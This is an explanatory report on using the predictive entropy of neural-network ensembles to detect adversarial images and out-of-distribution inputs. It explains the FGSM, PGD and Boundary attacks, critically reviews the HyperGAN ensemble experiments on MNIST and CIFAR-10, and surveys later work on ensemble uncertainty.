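# Predictive entropy as a detector of adversarial examples, and why diverse ensembles are hard to attack with small FGSM and PGD perturbations

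## What are FGSM and PGD attacks, and what does the entropy of an ensemble measure?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. People often cannot see the change, and the network often assigns its wrong answer a high probability. Some researchers try to build networks that resist such inputs, while others try to detect the inputs before anyone acts on the network's answer. One proposed detector uses an ensemble, a group of networks for the same task whose outputs are combined into one prediction. If the networks disagree about an input, the combined prediction spreads over several classes and its entropy, a standard measure of spread, rises. High entropy therefore suggests that the input is adversarial, or at least unlike the training data.

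Ratzlaff and Li (2019), in *HyperGAN*, proposed a way to generate very large ensembles and reported that adversarial examples with small perturbations are hard to find against them. They searched with two standard gradient attacks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). Difficulty finding such examples does not prove that none exist, and writing the attack as an optimisation problem shows why.

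### The attack as a maximisation

A classifier with weights θ takes an input x and returns a probability for each class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label y. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. Training changes θ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to raise it. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write the attacker's problem in the standard form, with η for the perturbation:

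maximise L(θ, x + η, y) over all η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

The L∞ norm ‖η‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker may therefore change every pixel, but none by more than ε. This report measures ε on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The permitted inputs form a box around x, called the ε-ball.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that if the loss is small even at the worst point in the ball, no permitted perturbation fools the network. But the loss of a deep network has many local maxima as a function of its input, so gradient methods aren't guaranteed to find the highest one. If the network misclassifies the point an attack returns, that point is an adversarial example. Otherwise the attack has failed, but an adversarial example may still exist elsewhere in the ball.

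The radius matters a great deal when comparing results. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both are now common choices. The MNIST radius is large, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and a person can still read a digit after a change of that size. With a radius above 0.5, an attacker could turn any image a uniform grey. The HyperGAN paper gives ε = 0.01 as an example of a small perturbation, which is a thirtieth of the usual MNIST radius.

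### FGSM takes one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, deriving it from a linear model. Suppose the model's output is the dot product of a weight vector w with the input. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the output by the dot product of w and η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker makes the output change as large as possible by moving each pixel by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. These changes all push the output in the same direction, so with n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the output moves by εmn. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at ε = 0.01 the output moves by 7.84 times the average weight magnitude, even though no pixel moves by more than a hundredth of its range.

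A deep network is not linear, but close to x its loss behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. Putting the gradient in place of w gives the attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM requires only one gradient computation. It finds the exact worst point in the ball for logistic regression, and an approximation that often suffices for deep networks. At ε = 0.25, a maxout network (a type of deep network) misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples that Goodfellow and colleagues made from MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

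### PGD takes many

FGSM uses the gradient at x and nowhere else. If the loss surface bends within the ball, the direction that looked best at the start may be a poor one further out. PGD takes shorter steps and looks again after each:

1. Start at x, or at a random point in the ε-ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
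4. Project back into the ball: reset any pixel that now lies further than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. A stronger version then restarts from other random points and keeps the result with the highest loss.

The PGD update is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of 0.01, for a total of 0.4, which is more than enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the ball. On CIFAR-10, they used steps of 2/255, taking seven during training and twenty for their hardest test.

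Measured robustness depends on how well the attack searches for a harmful perturbation. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on PGD examples to make it resistant, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after an attack, was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, all at the same radius. Each robust accuracy figure is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation, and a better search lowers the bound.

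Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient methods would find little that PGD misses. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods would not find them. Their evidence concerns single networks with usable gradients, so it does not necessarily apply to an ensemble, or to a model with gradient masking, where the gradients are zero, noisy or misleading.

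### Where the ensemble comes from

The simplest way to get an ensemble is to train the same network several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, start each network from different random weights, train it on the full training set in a different random order, and recommend five networks as a default. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data (bagging), but got worse results. A resample holds only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks generally do better with more data. Training from different random weights remains a standard baseline. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) says it is widely regarded as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates, though the training compute grows in proportion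 to the number of networks.

Dropout takes less compute than training several networks separately. It switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If it is left on at test time, each pass uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different prediction. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which uses random restarts, notes that independent starts encourage networks to settle in different regions of the loss landscape. Dropout lacks this advantage because all its networks come from one training run.

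A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from the distribution is a member of the ensemble. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a deep network. Feng and colleagues describe Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling procedure, as the gold standard for approximating it, but in practice it is limited to models with at most a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution and works for much larger models, and dropout at test time can be interpreted as a basic version of it.

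In HyperGAN, Ratzlaff and Li train a generator network to turn random noise into the complete weights of a classifier. Producing each new classifier takes only one pass through the generator, so ensembles of 100 or even 1,000 members become practical.

Researchers praise all of these ensembles for their diversity, which can mean differences in the members' weights, predictions or input gradients. Entropy depends only on the predictions, so two networks with identical outputs contribute no disagreement to it, even if their weights are entirely different.

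### Predictive entropy and mutual information

Take M networks and write pₘ(y) for the probability that network m assigns to class y, given the input. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average:

p̄(y) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y)

Ratzlaff and Li average this way to measure accuracy, but in their adversarial test they sum the logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. An attacker can attack the whole ensemble by running FGSM or PGD on the loss of p̄. Some papers instead average the gradients of the members' separate losses, which Feng and colleagues call a weaker attack for the usual convex losses.

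The entropy of a set of class probabilities p is

H[p] = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 for ten. Predictive entropy is H[p̄], the entropy of the averaged prediction. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) call it the most widely accepted measure of a model's uncertainty, but they also report objections to it on theoretical grounds and for particular uses.

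Predictive entropy can be high for two unrelated reasons. Each network may be unsure by itself, or the networks may be sure of different things. To separate these, compute the entropy of each member and average the results, which gives (1/M) Σₘ H[pₘ]. The remainder is the mutual information, I:

H[p̄] = (1/M) Σₘ H[pₘ] + I

As it stands this only defines I as a difference, and it takes a line of algebra to see why that difference measures disagreement. Because p̄ is the average of the pₘ, we can write H[p̄] as −(1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) log p̄(y), where the inner sum runs over classes. Subtracting the members' average entropy leaves

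I = (1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) log [pₘ(y) / p̄(y)]

For each member, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that member's probabilities from the average. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Mutual information is the mean of these divergences across members, so it is zero exactly when all members give the same output. It never exceeds the predictive entropy.

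In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) describe mutual information, a term from information theory, as what one would learn about the network's weights from the label of an input. They associate it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data near that input. The members' average entropy corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Some researchers measure the spread of the members' probabilities directly, and Smith and Gal show that the variance of these probabilities is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information.

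An example with two networks and two classes shows how these quantities behave. If a network assigns the classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, its entropy is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056 nats.

| Outputs of the two networks | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
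| (0.50, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.99) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When the networks confidently predict different classes, predictive entropy reaches its maximum and nearly all of it is mutual information. An attack that fools one network but not the other produces this pattern. When both networks split their probability evenly, predictive entropy is just as high but mutual information is zero. A badly written digit that could be a 1 or a 7 can have this effect without an attack, and Smith and Gal warn that a detector based on predictive entropy will raise a false alarm on it.

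Now suppose the true class is the first and both networks output (0.01, 0.99). The attack has fooled both, and predictive entropy is 0.056 nats. A clean image that both networks classify correctly at (0.99, 0.01) has the same entropy. Neither entropy nor mutual information separates the two inputs, so the detector depends on the attack failing against some members.

### From a score to a detector

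An entropy detector flags every input whose predictive entropy exceeds a chosen threshold τ. A system might refuse to answer on flagged inputs or pass them to a person. With τ = 0.3 in the example above, the detector flags the contradictory pair and the undecided pair but not the unanimously fooled pair.

A lower threshold catches more attacked inputs but also flags more clean ones. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Plotting the first against the second for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) explains that the area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores above a randomly chosen clean one. A score that does not separate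 the two groups has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. A value well below 0.5 means that attacked inputs tend to have lower entropy than clean ones.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs and, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes, does not change with how common positive cases are. This is useful for comparing detectors but can mislead anyone planning to deploy one. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which looks good on an ROC curve. If one input in a thousand is an attack, roughly 98% of the detector's alarms are false. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) recommends adding a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, when the numbers of positive and negative cases differ greatly.

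An AUROC is also specific to the attack that produced the attacked inputs. A detector can separate attacked inputs from clean ones almost perfectly when the attack is crude, yet do no better than chance when the attack is carefully designed.

### What the attacker knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says researchers should state a threat model, which covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The ε-ball defines the capabilities. The attacker's assumed knowledge varies more, and the results depend on it.

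A transfer attacker, who has no access to the target network, makes adversarial examples against a substitute, and these often work on the target too. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to networks learning similar functions when they train on the same task, so that a perturbation aligned with one network's gradient also tends to raise another's loss. They trained twelve MNIST networks from different random seeds and averaged them. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 aimed at the whole ensemble, and 87.9% on examples aimed at only one member. Transfer attacks can also be much less effective than direct ones. The resistant CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64.2% accuracy against seven-step PGD examples from an independently trained copy of itself, compared with 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradients.

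A white-box attacker has the model and its weights, and so can compute exact gradients, but authors have used the term loosely. Athalye and Carlini (2018) observe in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that many papers claim white-box security only against an attacker who does not know the defence exists. The ambiguity matters for entropy detectors because someone who holds every member's weights and runs PGD on the classification loss has white-box access to the classifier, but his attack ignores the threshold τ.

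An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the defence. Against an entropy detector, he needs an input that the ensemble misclassifies and whose predictive entropy stays below τ. He can search for one by running PGD on the loss minus a multiple of the entropy, so that each step pushes towards a wrong answer and towards agreement among the members. There is no standard way to choose such an objective. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose authors had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks must be carefully tuned to each defence and cannot be automated. Even a well-designed adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, for the same reason that PGD does.

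## What did the HyperGAN experiment show about entropy and small perturbations?

The ensembles that Ratzlaff and Li generated with HyperGAN had higher predictive entropy than several alternatives on both unfamiliar images and adversarial examples. But the adversarial comparison was uneven, and the high entropy could come from the ensembles' diversity, their size, or how the researchers scored the attack.

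### From noise to a working classifier

HyperGAN generates a network's weights from 256 random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. For MNIST, the network has two convolutional layers of 32 filters each, followed by a linear layer that scores the ten digits. It has 31,520 weights, not counting biases. The layers have to fit together, since each takes the previous layer's output as its input. A component called the mixer therefore converts the random numbers into three correlated vectors of 128 numbers, one for each layer, and three separate generators expand these vectors into the layers' weights.

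At each training step, HyperGAN draws new noise, builds a new classifier, runs it on a batch of images and computes the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss passes back through the classifier's weights to the generators and the mixer. A conventional generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to imitate a set of examples, so using one here would require training many classifiers first. HyperGAN doesn't need them because it learns directly from the classification loss.

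That loss does not reward variety. The generators could minimise it by producing the single best network every time, whatever the noise. To discourage this, Ratzlaff and Li add a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the mixer's output from samples of a Gaussian. In simplified form, training minimises

E[L(G(Q(s)), x, y)] + β · d(Q(s), P)

where s is the noise, Q the mixer, G the generators and P the Gaussian. The discriminator estimates d, the distance between the mixer's output and P, and β sets how much that distance counts.

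The discriminator examines the mixer's output instead of the weights, because Ratzlaff and Li found it difficult to train one on the weights. This keeps the generators' inputs varied, but the generators could still map different inputs to similar networks. When the researchers removed either the mixer or the discriminator on CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly changed but the weights varied less, especially without the mixer. The weights also varied less as training went on, and the researchers suggest that stopping early may preserve the variation. In a Bayesian ensemble, the spread should reflect how little the data constrain the weights. HyperGAN's spread also depends on when training stops, so its entropy is harder to interpret as a measure of missing data.

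A single generated network classified 98.64% of MNIST test images correctly, and an average of 100 networks classified 99.31% correctly. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 76.32% and 77.71%.

### What the weight-diversity table measures

To support their claim of greater diversity, Ratzlaff and Li measured the length (the 2-norm) of each layer's weight vector in the MNIST networks and computed its mean and standard deviation across networks. They compared HyperGAN with ten ordinarily trained networks and with ten from Adversarial Posterior Distillation (APD), an earlier method that trains a GAN on snapshots from a Bayesian sampling run. The percentages below are the standard deviation divided by the mean.

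| Method | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer | Linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperGAN | 7.49 ± 1.59 (21%) | 51.10 ± 10.62 (21%) | 22.01 ± 6.01 (27%) |
| Ordinary training | 27.05 ± 0.31 (1%) | 160.51 ± 0.51 (0.3%) | 5.97 ± 0.06 (1%) |
| APD | 2.63 ± 0.22 (8%) | 5.01 ± 0.41 (8%) | 17.4 ± 1.43 (8%) |

HyperGAN's layers vary far more in length than those of ordinary networks, but length is a poor measure of how much layers differ, because two vectors of equal length can point in unrelated directions. If the second layers of two ordinary networks were at right angles, they would be 227 units apart, more than four times the average length of a HyperGAN second layer, and the table would still show almost no variation between them.

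The length of a layer's weights can also vary without changing the network's predictions. In a network with ReLU or leaky-ReLU units, one can multiply a filter's weights by a positive factor and divide the matching weights in the next layer by the same factor, and the output stays the same. HyperGAN's MNIST classifiers use leaky ReLUs, so two of them could have very different layer lengths and still make identical predictions. *A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks* (Deutsch, Nijkamp and Yang, 2019) describes a similar weight generator and excludes this variation by rescaling every filter to a standard length before measuring diversity. The same rescaling would remove the kind of variation in the HyperGAN table from every layer but the last. Deutsch and colleagues also suspect that a generator can put much of its variety into filters that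 the next layer then cancels with very small weights.

Ratzlaff and Li's supplementary results weaken the comparison further. When they trained ten ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, the lengths varied by 23% to 29% in four of the five layers, about as much as HyperGAN's did on MNIST. The finding that ordinary ensembles have low diversity by this measure comes from one small MNIST architecture.

Accuracy is better evidence that HyperGAN's networks compute different functions. Averaging the predictions of 100 of them cut the MNIST error from 1.36% to 0.69%, which could not happen if the networks were identical. Ratzlaff and Li do not report the accuracy of an ordinary ensemble of the same size, so this result does not show that HyperGAN's networks differ more than an ordinary ensemble's.

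### Entropy on unfamiliar images

Before running any attacks, Ratzlaff and Li tested whether entropy rises on images from outside the training classes. They trained on MNIST and tested on notMNIST, a set of greyscale images of the letters A to J in the same format. On CIFAR-10 they trained on five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) and tested on the other five. They compared HyperGAN with ordinary ensembles, APD, dropout left on at test time, and multiplicative normalising flows (MNF), a method that randomly rescales and shifts a network's weights. In both tests, HyperGAN had higher entropy overall on the unfamiliar images than the other methods did. The notMNIST letters that still received low entropy looked like plausible digits.

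The two researchers plotted the distribution of entropy on the unfamiliar images. A detector also needs low entropy on familiar images, since a model that is unsure about everything would have high entropy on unfamiliar ones too. An AUROC would have measured how well entropy separates the two groups, and the researchers reported one in later work with others. In *Generative Particle Variational Inference via Estimation of Functional Gradients*, Ratzlaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained a new kind of generator, GPVI, whose samples should follow the Bayesian distribution over weights. They trained on six classes of each dataset, treated the other four as outliers and used ten networks for every method.

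GPVI had a small advantage over an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Its AUROC was 0.988 against 0.972 on MNIST, and 0.677 against 0.652 on CIFAR-10, where neither detects outliers well. Other factors mattered more than having a generator. Stein variational gradient descent, which trains a fixed group of networks jointly, scored slightly higher than GPVI, at 0.989 and 0.683, while a version of it with a generator scored 0.958 and 0.636, below the ordinary ensemble on both datasets. Ratzlaff and colleagues' main experiments include neither HyperGAN nor an adversarial attack, so they do not test the earlier adversarial result.

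### The attack on MNIST ensembles

Ratzlaff and Li treat adversarial examples as an extreme case of out-of-distribution data. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of both problems, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) put the two in different categories because a new class changes what an image means, while an adversarial perturbation slightly changes only its appearance. They use the term "unified robustness" for methods that handle both, and specify that the attacks in this setting target the classifier and not the detector. The HyperGAN test fits that description, since the FGSM and PGD perturbations were designed to change the ensemble's answer, not to keep its entropy low.

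The hypothesis was that one adversarial image would not fool every network HyperGAN could generate, so newly generated networks would disagree about it. The test went as follows:

1. Generate an ensemble of 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 networks and combine them by adding their logits with equal weights.
2. Attack the whole ensemble with FGSM or PGD until the image "completely fools the whole ensemble".
3. Generate a new ensemble of the same size.
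4. Measure the predictive entropy of the new ensemble on the attacked image.

For comparison, Ratzlaff and Li attacked ordinary ensembles of 5 and 10 networks. For each of APD, MNF and dropout, they attacked one sampled network and measured entropy across 100 sampled networks.

HyperGAN's predictive entropy on the attacked images approached 2.303 nats, the maximum for ten classes, and was higher than that of ordinary ensembles, even those of the same size. In the caption to these results, the HyperGAN paper adds that for large ensembles "it is hard to find adversarial examples with small norms", and gives ε = 0.01 as an example. It does not report how many attacks succeeded at that or any other radius.

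In a separate test of transfer, Ratzlaff and Li made adversarial examples against one generated network and tried them on 500 others. The examples fooled 50% to 70% of those networks, and FGSM examples transferred better than PGD ones. Most of the new networks were typically wrong, which is poor robustness, although the disagreement between them is useful for detection. There is no matching figure for ordinarily trained networks of the same design, so it is unclear whether 50% to 70% is low.

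Suppose that an attack transfers to 60% of the networks, the other 40% are right, and every network is confident. If the wrong networks all choose the same class, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.67 nats. If they spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it has 1.99 nats. An entropy near 2.303 nats therefore requires either that more than 60% of the networks fail, with their errors spread over many classes, or that many individual networks are unsure. Mutual information would distinguish these cases, but Ratzlaff and Li report only the total entropy.

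Ratzlaff and Li also tried the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, only the class that the ensemble ranks first. It starts from a large perturbation that already causes an error and shrinks it step by step while the error persists, so more calls to the model produce a smaller perturbation. The results below are probably entropies in nats. Ratzlaff and Li do not name the unit, but every value is below 2.303 and they describe the performance as similar to that in the gradient tests.

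| Ensemble size | 100 calls | 500 calls | 1,000 calls | 2,000 calls | 5,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.85 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.79 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.72 |

If the values in the table are entropies, ensemble size matters surprisingly little. Between 500 and 2,000 calls, the entropy of the 1,000-network ensemble is at most 0.03 nats above that of the 5-network ensemble, and at 5,000 calls the gap is 0.17 nats. Entropy also falls as the perturbation shrinks. For the two smallest ensembles, it drops most steeply in the last column, so the values have not settled by the end of the table. The table includes no ordinary ensemble for comparison.

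### The comparison with ordinary ensembles

Ratzlaff and Li argue that their set-up puts HyperGAN at a disadvantage because the attacker knew a full ensemble instead of one network. This is true of the comparison with APD, MNF and dropout, but not of the comparison with ordinary ensembles, which the attacker also knew in full.

The more important difference is in the scoring. HyperGAN was scored using a fresh ensemble after the attack, but the description of the experiment mentions no second set of ordinary networks, so the ordinary ensembles were presumably scored using the same networks that the attack had just fooled. In that case the tests were not equivalent, because the attack had to transfer to unseen networks for HyperGAN but had already succeeded on every network scored in the ordinary ensembles. Networks that an attack has fooled together may well agree on the wrong class, which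 produces low entropy however diverse they are. A fair comparison would train 20 ordinary networks, attack ten of them and measure entropy on the other ten.

The fresh draw helps most in small ensembles, because the random variation in an average of N networks shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. An average of five generated networks keeps about 45% of the variation of a single network, so a new draw can behave quite differently from the one under attack. With 1,000 networks, only about 3% remains, and a new draw is almost the same classifier. The difference in scoring therefore matters most at 5 and 10 networks, the only sizes tested for ordinary ensembles.

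High entropy at 100 or 1,000 networks needs another explanation. Perhaps the attack stopped soon after the ensemble's prediction changed, which would leave the image near a boundary between classes, where the ensemble is uncertain. Continuing the attack might have lowered the entropy. Diversity could also be the cause, but no ordinary ensemble in the adversarial test had 100 members, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of size. Training 100 ordinary MNIST networks this small would have taken little compute and made that comparison possible.

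### How small ε = 0.01 is on MNIST

A greyscale image usually has 256 brightness levels, so at ε = 0.01 an attacker may change each pixel by about two and a half levels, or two after rounding. The remark that adversarial examples are hard to find at this radius would be informative if they were easy to find against a single undefended network, but Ratzlaff and Li do not report that comparison.

A rough calculation suggests that small FGSM perturbations may rarely fool a single network either. The single maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. If we assume, for illustration, that the smallest ε that fools the network is spread evenly between 0 and 0.25 across those images, FGSM at ε = 0.01 would fool it on 3.6% of all images. The true share depends on the network and could be higher or lower. It would be lower if most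 digits lie far from a class boundary. PGD would fool the network on somewhat more images. Averaging many networks may still weaken a small gradient step, because their gradients partly cancel, but testing this requires comparing success rates for one network and for many at the same ε.

A low success rate would also change what the entropy curve means at small radii. If the curve includes only successful attacks, it describes a small, unusual group of images that were already close to being misclassified. Ratzlaff and Li show that unperturbed MNIST digits with high entropy tend to be ambiguous, so the attack might contribute little to the high entropy of this group. If the curve also includes failed attacks, high entropy at ε = 0.01 would mean that the ensemble is unsure about digits that have barely changed, and a detector would raise many false alarms. Measuring the entropy of the same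 images before the attack would show whether the attack raised it.

Deutsch and colleagues ran the closest independent test. They generated one MNIST classifier, used a fast gradient attack to push each validation image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and recorded which values of ε between 0 and 0.24 succeeded. They then tried the same images on an ensemble of 100 generated networks, and the attack succeeded less often than against the single network. They also ran this comparison on networks from MNF. But they optimised the attack against one network rather than the ensemble, so some of the drop reflects imperfect transfer. They did not measure entropy.

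## How well does ensemble entropy flag inputs unlike the training data?

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is of a kind absent from the training data. Researchers were using ensemble entropy to detect OOD inputs before HyperGAN, and they have tested it more thoroughly for this purpose than for detecting attacks. Entropy usually rises on OOD inputs, but other scores often detect them better.

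### Why networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Training fits each network's outputs to the labels of the training images, so networks that start from different random weights give similar outputs on those images and on others like them. On images unlike the training data, the training loss does not directly constrain the outputs, so they can differ from one network to another.

A linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels, shows how this happens. Suppose one corner pixel is blank (zero) in every training image. The gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel's weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so the gradient is always zero and the weight keeps its random starting value. The weight has no effect on an ordinary digit, because it is multiplied by zero. But if an image has ink in that corner, each member of the ensemble adds a different random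 amount to its class scores. When those amounts are large enough, the members choose different classes and the entropy of the averaged prediction rises.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a linear case like this one. The variance between the members' outputs is α²‖P_N x‖², where α is the scale of the random starting weights and ‖P_N x‖ is the length of the input's component in directions the training data never covered. An exact Bayesian calculation gives τ²‖P_N x‖², where τ is the scale of the weights expected before seeing any data. Disagreement grows as the input becomes less familiar, but it also depends on α, a setting of the training procedure, so doubling α quadruples the variance even when the data stay the same. The paper also proves that when the training objective has a single best predictor, long enough training drives the disagreement to zero,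 even where the data don't determine the answer.

### The first deep-ensemble tests

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST digits and computed predictive entropy on MNIST test digits and notMNIST letters. Entropy stayed low on the digits but rose on the letters as they added networks to the ensemble. With dropout, it rose more slowly, and some letters still had entropy near zero. The researchers saw a similar contrast when they trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and tested on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they trained on dogs and tested on everything else, and uncertainty estimates for the unfamiliar classes improved as the ensemble grew.

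Their method includes optional training on FGSM examples at ε = 0.01, which made entropy on the letters rise slightly faster as the ensemble grew. They also mixed digits with letters and kept only predictions whose top class probability exceeded a threshold. Dropout was often wrong even at high thresholds, while the ensembles were much more reliable.

These results established the practice, but the researchers plotted the entropies as histograms and did not report AUROC. The paired datasets were also fairly easy to tell apart, since a photograph of a frog looks very different from a house number.

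### How much the disagreement contributes

Predictive entropy is the members' average entropy plus their mutual information, and the argument about random starting weights concerns only the mutual information. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the two parts separately. They trained five ResNet-50 image classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes, then tried to detect nine sets of other images, ranging from closely related ImageNet classes to colonoscopy frames and random noise.

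| Score | Mean AUROC over nine sets | AUROC on iNaturalist (plants and animals) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 0.896 |
| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 0.882 | 0.911 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 | 0.917 |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 0.820 |

The members' average entropy detected unfamiliar images as well as predictive entropy did, even though it ignores disagreement between members. Mutual information did worse than a single network. Unfamiliar images often make each member spread its probability over many classes. Xia and Bouganis explain that the members' outputs then look alike, so they can't disagree much. The ensemble still helps because its members make different mistakes in separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and averaging their scores cancels some of those mistakes.

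Schweighofer and colleagues found much the same on smaller images. They tested ensembles of ten networks on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and a measure of epistemic uncertainty performed best on only one pair. Epistemic measures did better at detecting CIFAR-10 images with moderate blur, noise or other corruption, where the classes were familiar.

Disagreement helps more in some other settings. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a test in which a five-network ensemble trained on hospital records from intensive-care patients had to flag records from newborns. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.701 for the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class. This result came from a single trained ensemble. *COOkeD* (2025) combines an ordinary image classifier with two classifiers based on CLIP, a model that relates images to text.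 Averaging the three classifiers' separate MSP scores, which discards their disagreement, gave the worst results of the scores compared. Their disagreement may be more informative because the classifiers differ in kind, not only in their random starting weights.

### An ensemble against one larger network

Larger ensembles need more compute, so a larger single network is a natural alternative. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested ensembles of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). They measured uncertainty as 1 − Σ p(y)², which, like entropy, splits into the members' average uncertainty and a term for their disagreement.

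The ensemble members disagreed more on images from a different source than on the original test images. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally unsure on average, the difference was at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore adds almost no evidence that an image comes from a different source once the individual networks' uncertainty is known.

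Abe and colleagues also matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set with the same classes. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. They conclude that an ensemble is a convenient way to get better predictions, but a suitable larger network can provide the same benefits.

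This evidence covers new or corrupted images of familiar classes, and the comparison with the wider network concerns the quality of predictions. Results are mixed on the separate task of detecting unfamiliar classes. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares an ensemble of three DenseNet-121 networks with one ResNet-50. The single network was generally better with the GradNorm detection score, while the ensemble was better with the other scores, in some cases by a wide margin.

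Mutual information may become a weaker signal as networks grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that disagreement within ensembles of language models falls as a power law in model size. A possible reason, given in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), is that a large network may behave somewhat like an average of many models. Disagreement between such averages tends to zero as the number of models in each average grows.

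### Entropy against other detection scores

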